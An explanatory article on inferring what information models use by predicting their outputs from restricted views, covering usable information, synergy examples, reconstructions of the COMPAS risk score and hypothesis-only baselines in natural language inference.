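# Predicting a Model's Outputs from Restricted Views of Its Inputs, Activations or Reasoning

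## How prediction from a restricted view works

Prediction from a restricted view is a way to study what information a machine-learning model uses. A researcher hides part of what the model had when it produced its outputs, gives the rest to a predictor, and counts how many of the outputs the predictor matches. Depending on the study, the hidden part may be one sentence of a pair, the image that goes with an exam question, most of the pixels of a photograph, or the end of a chain of thought (the text a language model writes before its answer).

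Many versions of the method need only records of inputs and outputs, so outsiders can apply them to a model whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow. For example, if a predictor without access to the images reproduces nearly all of a model's answers about them, the model may make little use of the images.

That inference is weaker than it looks. A predictor can reproduce a model's outputs from information the model doesn't use, if that information is correlated with what the model does use. It can also fail completely when given information the model needs. Both happen even in models with two yes-or-no inputs.

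### The procedure

To study how a target model uses information, researchers test how well a predictor can reproduce its outputs from a restricted view, which is the part of the target model's inputs, internal activations or reasoning that the predictor may see. The predictor can be a trained classifier, a prompted language model, a person, or the target model itself with something removed. Recovery is how well the predictor does, measured either as a rate of agreement with the target model's outputs or in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

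A recovery rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions, a predictor that sees nothing and always guesses "yes" recovers 90% of its outputs. So researchers also choose a smaller or different view as a baseline and subtract its recovery rate from the original view's. The smallest baseline contains no input, so the predictor can use only the overall frequencies of the outputs. A more demanding baseline contains everything except the piece being studied.

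Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, carried out the full procedure on over six million product listings from Etsy, an online marketplace, to test whether listings had become more informative to AI shopping agents since the release of ChatGPT. The target model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, in effect picked each listing or passed over it. They fine-tuned a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict those decisions from the listing's text. For a baseline, they fine-tuned a second copy on the same decisions with an empty input in place of the text. Listings from after the release carried 0.143 bits more information about the decisions than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest increase possible. This means GPT-5-mini's choices became more predictable from the text, but finding out which words influenced them would require an experiment that edits the listings.

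Leakage can also spoil a study at this stage. It occurs when a view reveals the output through something other than the information it is supposed to carry, for example when an explanation states the answer.

### Running the model on less, or training a predictor on less

Two different designs fit the description so far. The researcher can run the target model with something removed, or leave the target model alone and train a new predictor on the restricted view.

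A model may do badly with part of its input missing because it has lost information or because the damaged input is unlike anything in its training data. A new predictor trained only on damaged inputs avoids the second problem, but it learns whatever regularities those inputs contain, whether or not the target model uses them.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, used both designs in one study. They trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, and studied how much an extra 512 tokens (word pieces) of earlier text improves prediction. They trained one model without the extra text and one with it, and took the gap between their prediction errors as the benefit of the extra text. For each kind of damage to that text, such as shuffling the words or deleting some of them, they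 trained another model on the damaged version and measured the effect of the damage as the share of the benefit that disappeared.

Deleting every word except the nouns removed only 20% of the benefit for the 256 tokens just after the damaged stretch. Keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13%. When O'Connor and Andreas instead trained a model on intact text and damaged the text only at test time, the deletions hurt predictions badly, including some deletions that had removed no usable information when models were trained on the damaged text. Shuffling words within groups of three did fairly little harm in both setups.

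The retrained models show that articles and prepositions from hundreds of words back carry very little information about what comes next. The test-time results alone might suggest that they carry a good deal, because the particular model tested does predict less accurately when those words are removed.

Information can also be removed in several ways. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods partly by how they remove a feature. Some set it to zero or to a default such as a grey pixel. Others average the model's output over many possible values of the missing feature. Still others train a surrogate to match the target model's outputs from partial inputs, or train a separate model for every subset of features.

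Covert and colleagues also worked out when these approaches give the same predictions. One approach is to fill in the missing features with values drawn from cases that match the visible ones, then average the target model's outputs over the fill-ins. A surrogate trained perfectly under a standard loss function makes the same predictions as this average. Separate models trained on the correct labels do too, but only if the target model was already the best possible predictor of those labels. Real target models aren't, which is one reason it matters whether a predictor is trained on the target model's outputs or on the correct labels.

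### The model's answers and the right answers

The goal can be to predict either the target model's outputs or the correct labels. Agreement measures how often the predictions match the model's outputs, and accuracy measures how often they match the correct labels, but papers do not always distinguish the two.

A predictor's accuracy on the questions can differ widely from its agreement with the target model. Suppose the predictor and the target each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They agree on every question if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if their mistakes never overlap. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the predictor has reproduced all of the target's errors or none of them.

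High accuracy from a restricted view shows that the data contain a shortcut for the task, as in the sentence-pair datasets whose labels a classifier can often guess from one of the two sentences. It doesn't show whether a given model takes that shortcut. O'Connor and Andreas scored their models against the words that came next, so their 20% figure measures what models of that kind can extract from English text. Frey and Ethayarajh scored against GPT-5-mini's decisions rather than any right answer.

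High agreement between a predictor and its target model can be misleading. Two competent systems agree on most questions just because both are right, even if they work from entirely different information. The target's errors are a better test, since a predictor that reproduces them has recovered information that knowledge of the subject would not supply.

Lopsided outputs inflate agreement as well, and for that there is a standard correction. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each answer:

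κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The predictor that always guesses "yes" for a model that says "yes" 90% of the time has p_o = p_e = 0.9, and so a kappa of zero. The correction can also be noticeable in less extreme cases. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what language models know about early literacy, used three language models to mark short answers. Pairs of these markers agreed on 92.8 to 96.4% of the English answers, with kappas of 0.773 to 0.897. However, kappa does not correct for agreement that occurs because both systems are right.

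### Usable information

Rates of agreement also ignore confidence, so a predictor that gives the right output a probability of 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Measuring in bits accounts for confidence. Most of this literature uses the measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

They started from a problem with Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. Let X be a message encrypted with RSA, whose public key everyone knows, and let Y be a label of the message, such as its topic. An observer with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the topic. But any real reader or classifier would learn almost nothing about the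 topic from the encrypted version, even though the plain text would be useful.

Xu and colleagues therefore fix a class of predictors, V, and measure what the best member of that class can do. Write f[X](Y) for the probability that predictor f gives to the true outcome Y after seeing X, and f[∅](Y) for the probability it gives after seeing nothing. The uncertainty left without and with the view is

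H_V(Y) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

(strictly an infimum, since a best predictor need not exist). Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V must allow a predictor to ignore its input. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Otherwise, it differs from mutual information in ways that suit machine learning. Computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message raises it from about zero to a useful amount without adding new facts. Usable information is also asymmetric, since Y may be easy to compute from X even when computing X from Y is infeasible.

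How much usable information a view contains depends on which predictors are allowed. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of predictors as a hypothesis about how the information is laid out. The paper studies probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A code that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as a good language model's activations, but a simple probe can use the activations but not the number.

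The dependence on V affects any claim about a target model. A predictor weaker than the target may have low recovery only because it cannot use information that the target uses easily. If the predictor is stronger, high recovery may come from patterns that the target cannot use.

Estimating the quantity takes two training runs. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune one copy of a model on inputs with their labels and another on empty inputs with the same labels, then compare the two on held-out data. If training doesn't find the best predictor in its class, the view looks less informative than it is, and Frey and Ethayarajh note that finding the best predictor is not guaranteed for large language models. Overfitting can also lower the estimate. On a sentence-pair task, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the estimate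 was lowest after ten passes through the data, though accuracy had barely fallen, because the models assigned less probability to correct answers well before they began to give wrong ones.

The same two models yield a score for each single example. With g trained on empty inputs and g′ trained on real ones, the pointwise V-information of input x and outcome y is

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

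The values for individual examples average to the usable information, but unlike the average, a single value can be negative. This happens when seeing the input makes the predictor less confident in the true outcome than it would have been without the input, and mislabelled examples are a common cause.

### What one view adds to another

The quantity of interest is usually what a view adds to a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues explain why subtracting the baseline's score from the view's score can fail to measure this. Most English words have a usual part of speech, so the word alone is enough to predict it in most cases. If activations encoded the part of speech only for the remaining, ambiguous cases, they would score worse than the word alone. The difference would be negative, even though the activations would contain exactly the information the word lacks.

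The remedy is to give the predictor the baseline both times. With C for the baseline view, conditional usable information is

I_V(X→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, X)

One probe receives the baseline and the activations together, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. Hewitt and colleagues tried this on ELMo, an early language model with two context-sensitive layers above a layer of plain word vectors. Simple subtraction gave an estimate of 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first of those two layers and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on the word vectors gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between layers was therefore in information the word vectors already contained.

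Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional form to a dataset of social media posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text gave BERT, a widely used language model, 0.724 bits of information about the label. A list of 50 potentially offensive words gave it 0.490 bits. The words still added 0.482 bits when the sentiment of the post was already known, which suggests that they do more than signal a negative tone. Because these are the dataset's labels, the result describes the dataset and what BERT can learn from it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shannon version of the conditional quantity to set an upper limit on how much accuracy a predictor can gain by reading a chain of thought as well as the prompt.

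### Two inputs are enough to separate recovery from reliance

A model relies on a piece of information if changing that information, with everything else fixed, would change its output. Recovery is a different property from reliance, and small examples show how much the two can differ.

Take two binary inputs, A and B. Each is 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, and they agree in 80% of cases. The target model outputs A and ignores B. A predictor that sees only B does best to guess B, and it recovers 80% of the outputs. With no view at all, the output is a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Given B, what remains is

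−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

so B supplies 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the output. (Case by case, B gains the predictor 0.678 bits whenever the inputs agree and loses it 1.322 bits whenever they differ.) Yet changing B never changes the output. The conditional measure gets this right: once a predictor has A, no uncertainty remains, and B adds nothing.

The example also shows how the earlier confusions lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the correct label is always B. A predictor given B then scores 100% against the labels but 80% against the model's outputs. Someone who mistook the first score for the second would conclude that the model uses B perfectly, when B has no effect on its output. Or suppose the researcher runs the target model itself with A blanked out to 0. The model then outputs 0 every time and matches its original outputs in half of the cases, while a new predictor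 given the same view matched 80%.

Here are the sums for this model and two others, assuming predictors that can compute any function of two bits.

| Target model and inputs | A alone | B alone | A added to B | B added to A | Output relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs A; inputs agree in 80% of cases | 1 bit | 0.278 bits | 0.722 bits | 0 bits | A |
| Outputs A XOR B; inputs independent | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | A and B |
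| Outputs A; B is an exact copy of A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | A |

A model that computes A XOR B outputs 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Changing either input always flips the output, so the model relies fully on both. But a predictor that sees only one input is right 50% of the time, which is chance. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, give this as the standard case of synergy, where inputs together carry information that neither carries alone. A low score from a single view is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the information in that view.

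The conditional measure detects the reliance here, at one full bit for each input, but only because the predictors are flexible enough. Logistic regression can do no better on XOR than predict 50-50 for every case, even when given both inputs, so the conditional measure for that class of predictors is also zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but very little usable information.

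Redundancy can also mask synergy. Griffith and Koch describe a two-bit output whose first bit can be determined from either input alone, while the second requires both. Each input alone carries 1 bit about the output and the pair carries 2, so the individual amounts add up to the total and the inputs seem to contribute independently. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, had traced misleading results of this kind to measures that mix redundancy with synergy, and proposed splitting the information into separate, nonnegative parts.

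In the last row of the table, B always equals A, so a predictor that already has B gains nothing from A. The conditional measure therefore gives A zero added information, even though the model reads only A. Covert and colleagues warn of the same effect in methods that remove one feature at a time, where each feature in a correlated group can score close to zero even though the group matters a great deal.

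In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used this example to argue about how to fill in a missing input when computing Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each one adds over every order of adding them. If the value filled in for A comes from cases with the same B, the unused input B receives half of the credit. If it comes from the overall distribution of A, regardless of B, then B receives none. Janzing and colleagues consider the second method correct because the inputs are causes of the output, and setting one of them by hand does not change the others.

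Covert and colleagues favour the first way because it respects how the features occur together. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model scored them as it did, and what would change the score, need an answer that is true to the model. Scientists who use a model to find out which genes matter need an answer that is true to the data, and for them it can be right to give credit to a correlated input that the model did not use. For questions about what a model relies on, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument.

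The method requires running the target model on inputs that never occur. If B is always an exact copy of A, models that output A, B, A AND B, or A OR B all leave identical records. No predictor can use those records to distinguish the models, however good it is and whichever view it gets. Running the models on A = 1 with B = 0, and then on the reverse, distinguishes all four.

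## Reconstructing the COMPAS risk score from public records

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that courts and jails in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the calculation secret, so outside researchers couldn't run COMPAS on invented cases to see what changed the score. Instead, between 2016 and 2020, several groups tried to infer how it works from a public file of scores and criminal records, and reached conflicting conclusions about race.

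### What the public file contained

Defendants answer some of the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire, and staff fill in the rest from criminal records. The items cover arrests and jail terms as well as broader circumstances, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. The software produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and the risk of a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

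Most of the 137 items don't affect these scores. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant wrote that the great majority measure a defendant's needs, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". But one input can combine many answers. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) used the developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales. They listed the questionnaire items behind each subscale and reported how many of those items they could compute from public records.

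| Subscale | Items | Items computable from public records | Score it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 | 4 | General |
| History of noncompliance | 5 | 3 | Violent |
| History of violence | 9 | 8 | Violent |
| Vocational/educational | 12 | 0 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 10 | 0 | General |

So the restricted view consisted of the two ages, plus 4 of 26 items for the general score and 11 of 26 for the violence score.

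Most of those records came from the news organisation ProPublica. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, which produced the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica limited the data to the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors from incorrect matches.

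### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor shifted the odds of a medium or high score rather than a low one when the other factors stayed the same. The factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether police arrested the person again within two years.

Across 6,172 defendants, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, facing a felony charge and not arrested again, ProPublica's coefficients imply an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. For the violence score, black defendants were 77% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

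Race therefore helps predict the score even when the predictor has age and criminal record. This doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, which does not appear in the published formula. The file lacked every item on work, education and drug use, and if any of those correlate with race, the estimated effect of race would include theirs. In that case, Black defendants would still get higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but the remedy would be to change those questions.

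ProPublica's better-known finding is that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white ones as medium or high risk. This comparison needs only scores and outcomes, so the missing inputs don't affect it, but it also can't show what the score depends on. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias and listed "misspecified regression models" among ProPublica's errors, but ProPublica stood by the regression.

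### A mimic model and a test for missing inputs

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained two models on the same public inputs, a mimic model to reproduce the COMPAS score and an outcome model to predict who reoffended. Training both keeps agreement with COMPAS separate from accuracy in predicting reoffending. Each model adds up one curve per input, plus optional terms for pairs of inputs, so the researchers could compare the two models' curves for age or race.

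They first tried the method on scores whose inputs were known. The Chicago police had released a file with 16 features and said their risk score used eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features too, so they carried information about the outcome that the police score ignored. This is good evidence that the method can tell used inputs from unused ones, at least when the file contains all the important inputs.

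For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models had similar curves for the number of prior offences, but the mimic model assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the reoffending data supported. The mimic model reproduced the scores poorly, however. Its root-mean-square error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and neither a linear model nor a more flexible random forest did better. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.9 points, so the public inputs accounted for roughly half of the variance in the score.

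Too little data could have caused this, or missing inputs. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 people only raised it to 2.1. That points to missing inputs, for which Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test:

1. Train the mimic model and record, for each person, how far its prediction is from the COMPAS score.
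2. Train the outcome model on the same inputs and record how far its prediction is from what that person did.
3. Measure the correlation between the two errors across people.
4. Check whether the confidence interval for the correlation excludes zero.

The reasoning is that if COMPAS uses an input such as drug use, and that input also predicts reoffending, then leaving it out would make both models err on the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13. For the Chicago score and two others, one for police stops and one for loans, the correlations were zero or very close to it.

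The test can't detect an input that COMPAS uses but that has no bearing on reoffending, because omitting it wouldn't affect the outcome model's errors. A positive result can also come from matching defendants to other people's criminal records, which gives both models the wrong inputs and could make both errors large even if no input were missing. With correlations this small, a few percent of bad matches might matter. The conclusion that inputs are missing is still right here, since the developer's guide lists inputs that the file lacks.

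### Recovering the age term from the lowest scores

Rudin and colleagues objected to this approach because a predictor that lacks some inputs uses the available ones as proxies, so its curve for age may look nothing like COMPAS's actual dependence on age. They instead tried to isolate the effect of age without fitting the rest of the score.

Rudin and colleagues start from the practitioners' guide, in which age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that lower the score. At any given age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone with no criminal history, no other risk factors and a first arrest at that same age. If the file contains such a person for most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the combined effect of the two age inputs, which are equal for these people, regardless of how many other inputs are unknown. They could check this assumption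 about the file only for the subscales they had data on.

The edge bends, although the guide's formula implies a straight line. The reconstructed general score, on the raw scale that COMPAS later converts to 1 to 10, falls by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score falls much more steeply among the youngest defendants, by 0.205 points per year up to about age 22.

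They used this result to criticize ProPublica's analysis. Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger than white defendants, so a regression that uses the wrong functional form for age can attribute part of age's effect to race. In the 2018 preprint, they wrongly said that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published regression sorts defendants into three bands, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The 2020 version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* says only that ProPublica assumed "a specific form for age" that appears to be incorrect.

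The corrected objection still has some force. On the reconstructed curve, the raw score falls by about 0.8 points between ages 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression does not distinguish between ages in that range.

To test whether the score depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from it and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the linear model's error from 0.572 to 0.562 and the best model's from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

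The bend in the age curve is well supported, but the claim that race matters little is not, because these numbers don't rule out a racial gap large enough to matter to a defendant. About half of the people in ProPublica's regression were black. With two groups of equal size, a difference of about 0.2 raw points between them would produce the linear model's improvement, and the difference would have to be larger if race overlaps with the other inputs. On the reconstructed age curve, 0.2 points corresponds to about four years of age for someone in their twenties and over six for someone in their forties.

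Rudin and colleagues also found defendants with long records and very low scores, including one with a history of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery who scored 1. Missing inputs can't explain these cases if such inputs only raise the score. The researchers suspected errors in the data entered into COMPAS, though a wrong match in the public file could produce the same pattern.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020, and Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that discussing transformations of the variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age nonlinearly. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that the tests for leftover age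 effects always included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age, and that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges.

In the original analysis, the general score seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, at least partly because the predictors had been given the wrong version of that input. When Rudin and colleagues recounted criminal history using arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared, and they now thought that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history.

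### The same accuracy from two features

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used the Broward data for a different purpose, to compare how well COMPAS, untrained people and simple formulas predict reoffending. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, a logistic regression with seven features was right 66.6% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%. A version with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

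In its response, equivant suggested that the two-feature formula had probably been tested on the same data used to build it, which would inflate its accuracy. That risk is small for a formula with two inputs and thousands of cases. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) later reported 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for its own statistical model on this dataset. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) notes that several commentators in the legal debate still cite the original result to argue that such instruments are no more accurate than laypeople.

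Dressel and Farid's formula uses only age and prior convictions and is about as accurate as COMPAS, but that doesn't show that COMPAS uses only those two inputs. They trained the formula on what defendants went on to do, not on their COMPAS scores, and two yes-or-no predictors with accuracies of 65.4% and 66.6% could agree on anywhere from 32% to almost 99% of defendants. Tan and colleagues' mimic models give more direct evidence that COMPAS uses something else. These models had age and prior offences among their inputs and were trained directly on the scores, yet their predictions were still off by about 2 points on a 10-point scale.

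Many formulas can predict reoffending equally well because it is hard to predict from any of the available information. Rudin and colleagues give an example of a simple model that predicts an arrest only for men aged 19 or 20, anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They report that even the most powerful machine-learning methods seem to predict reoffending no better than very simple rules.

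Even a formula that matched every score might not be the calculation that produced them. Hoffman (1960) made a similar point about human experts in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, which fitted formulas to the judgments of people who rated others' intelligence or sociability from test profiles. One judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.948 with a simple weighted sum of the test scores. Hoffman warned that this doesn't reveal the judge's mental process, because formulas that look different can give identical answers. For example, X + Y equals the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY whenever the sum is positive. He called such a formula "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. One psychologist in the study described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered only in combination. A formula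 built to follow that description had a correlation of 0.88 with his ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91.

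## Labelling sentence pairs from one sentence alone

Researchers studying language understanding have the complete input and can hide any part of it, whereas the COMPAS researchers were limited to what a public file contained.

The standard example is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and labels the hypothesis as an entailment (true if the premise is true), a contradiction (false if the premise is true) or neutral (the premise leaves it open). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. In 2018, two groups found that a classifier given only the hypothesis does far better than always guessing the most common label, even though the correct label depends on both sentences.

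### What the hypothesis gives away

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypotheses from ten NLI datasets. On six of them, it beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the most common label. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it labelled 69.0% correctly, against 34.3% for the baseline. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, the same type of classifier scored 52 to 54%, against a baseline of 35%.

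The clues come from the way SNLI's creators collected the sentences. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Most captions describe an activity, so for the false sentence workers often wrote that the person was asleep, which contradicts nearly any activity. Many captions describe dogs, so workers wrote about cats. Poliak and colleagues found that all the new sentences containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of those containing "sleeping".

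For the true sentence, workers often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For the sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a motive, so words like "tall" and "because" suggest the neutral label. Length does too, as about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, because the example about the dogs that workers were given included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

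Some hypothesis-only success comes from general knowledge about the world. One of the ten datasets asks about the participants in an event, and the classifier could often choose the right label because, for example, experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues count this as a different kind of bias, because it reflects regularities of the world rather than workers' habits.

Labels are even easier to predict from hypotheses written by language models than from those written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. BERT classifiers trained on the resulting hypotheses alone were 86 to 96% accurate, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict captions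 about something else.

How well a label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone also depends on the predictor, as the theory of usable information implies. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) repeated the test with T5-XXL, a much larger language model. T5-XXL reached 71% accuracy on SNLI, only four points above the classifier that uses words and word pairs, but 64% on MultiNLI, about ten points above. MultiNLI's hypotheses therefore seem to contain clues that the simpler classifier can't use.

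### Whether the full model uses the clues

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether leading NLI models take the shortcut even when given both sentences. They called a test example easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and hard if it didn't. The best of the three models they tested was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". Two years later, in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of the field, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) still took above-chance scores from part of the input as a sign that models learn to exploit such clues.

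The easy and hard scores support a weaker conclusion. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right is almost certainly using the premise. Misleading clues could explain why it scores about 21 points lower on the hard examples than on the easy ones, but the hard examples may also be more ambiguous or contain more labelling errors. On the easy examples, the clue and the premise lead to the same label, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the model used.

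Separating the two requires examples in which they disagree. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made 600 of them in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on SNLI. It reached an accuracy of 0.70 with only the hypothesis and 0.91 with both sentences. They did the same for a related task, in which a third sentence makes a neutral hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, learning that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. Accuracy on this task was 0.65 with the third sentence alone and 0.82 with all three.

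They then picked test examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain clues. The simple model was either RoBERTa without the context or a word-based classifier with the context. For 300 SNLI examples, they rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis, so a model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both versions. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she rides the ox in the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis.

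The full model's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 examples for each change of label, was as follows.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

Overall, the model was right on 73% of these examples. On the 300 edited examples from the related task, it was right on 76% of those whose new label was "more likely" and 75% of those whose new label was "less likely". The model shouldn't be expected to reach 100%, because people also disagreed about some of the edits. One of the two researchers wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. Their Cohen's kappa on SNLI was 0.78, which means they agreed on about 85% of the examples, since the three intended labels were equally common.

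The model did poorly on neutral examples changed to entailment, labelling only 21 of 50 correctly. This wasn't a general failure to answer "entailment", since it correctly labelled 90% of the examples changed from contradiction to entailment. One explanation is that the model used a shortcut. Neutral hypotheses contain added details that mark them as neutral, and those words were still there after the edit. Another explanation, which involves no shortcut, is that the new premise has to support every one of those details, so a small gap in the edit leaves the hypothesis neutral.

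The experiment shows that this model relies on the premise, but doesn't rule out that it also uses clues in the hypothesis. Testing for this would require rewording the hypothesis to remove a clue without changing the meaning. Srikanth and Rudinger accept that clues sometimes determine the model's answer, and treat a high hypothesis-only score as a warning that the full model might be ignoring the context.

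### Swapping in a random premise

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, run this kind of test without writing edits by hand. They replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label is neutral. They look at the examples that the model originally gave a label other than neutral, and define attentiveness as the percentage of these whose label changes after the replacement. The same test works for other tasks with two-part inputs, such as answering a question about a passage.

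The fine-tuned models' attentiveness depended strongly on the dataset. It was 97 to 100% on RTE, a small NLI dataset, and 47 to 82% on MultiNLI. The model with 47% attentiveness had an ordinary accuracy of only 60.9% with both sentences, about the same as the best hypothesis-only model, so it had probably learned little beyond the clues. But even models with accuracies around 90% often gave the same answer when the premise changed.

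Hypothesis-only scores predicted these differences poorly. Models were mostly attentive when the scores were close to the majority baseline, but could be attentive or not when the scores were high. The main example of high scores with attentive models is SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset on which a question-only model scored 98.5% but models were still 98 to 99% attentive.

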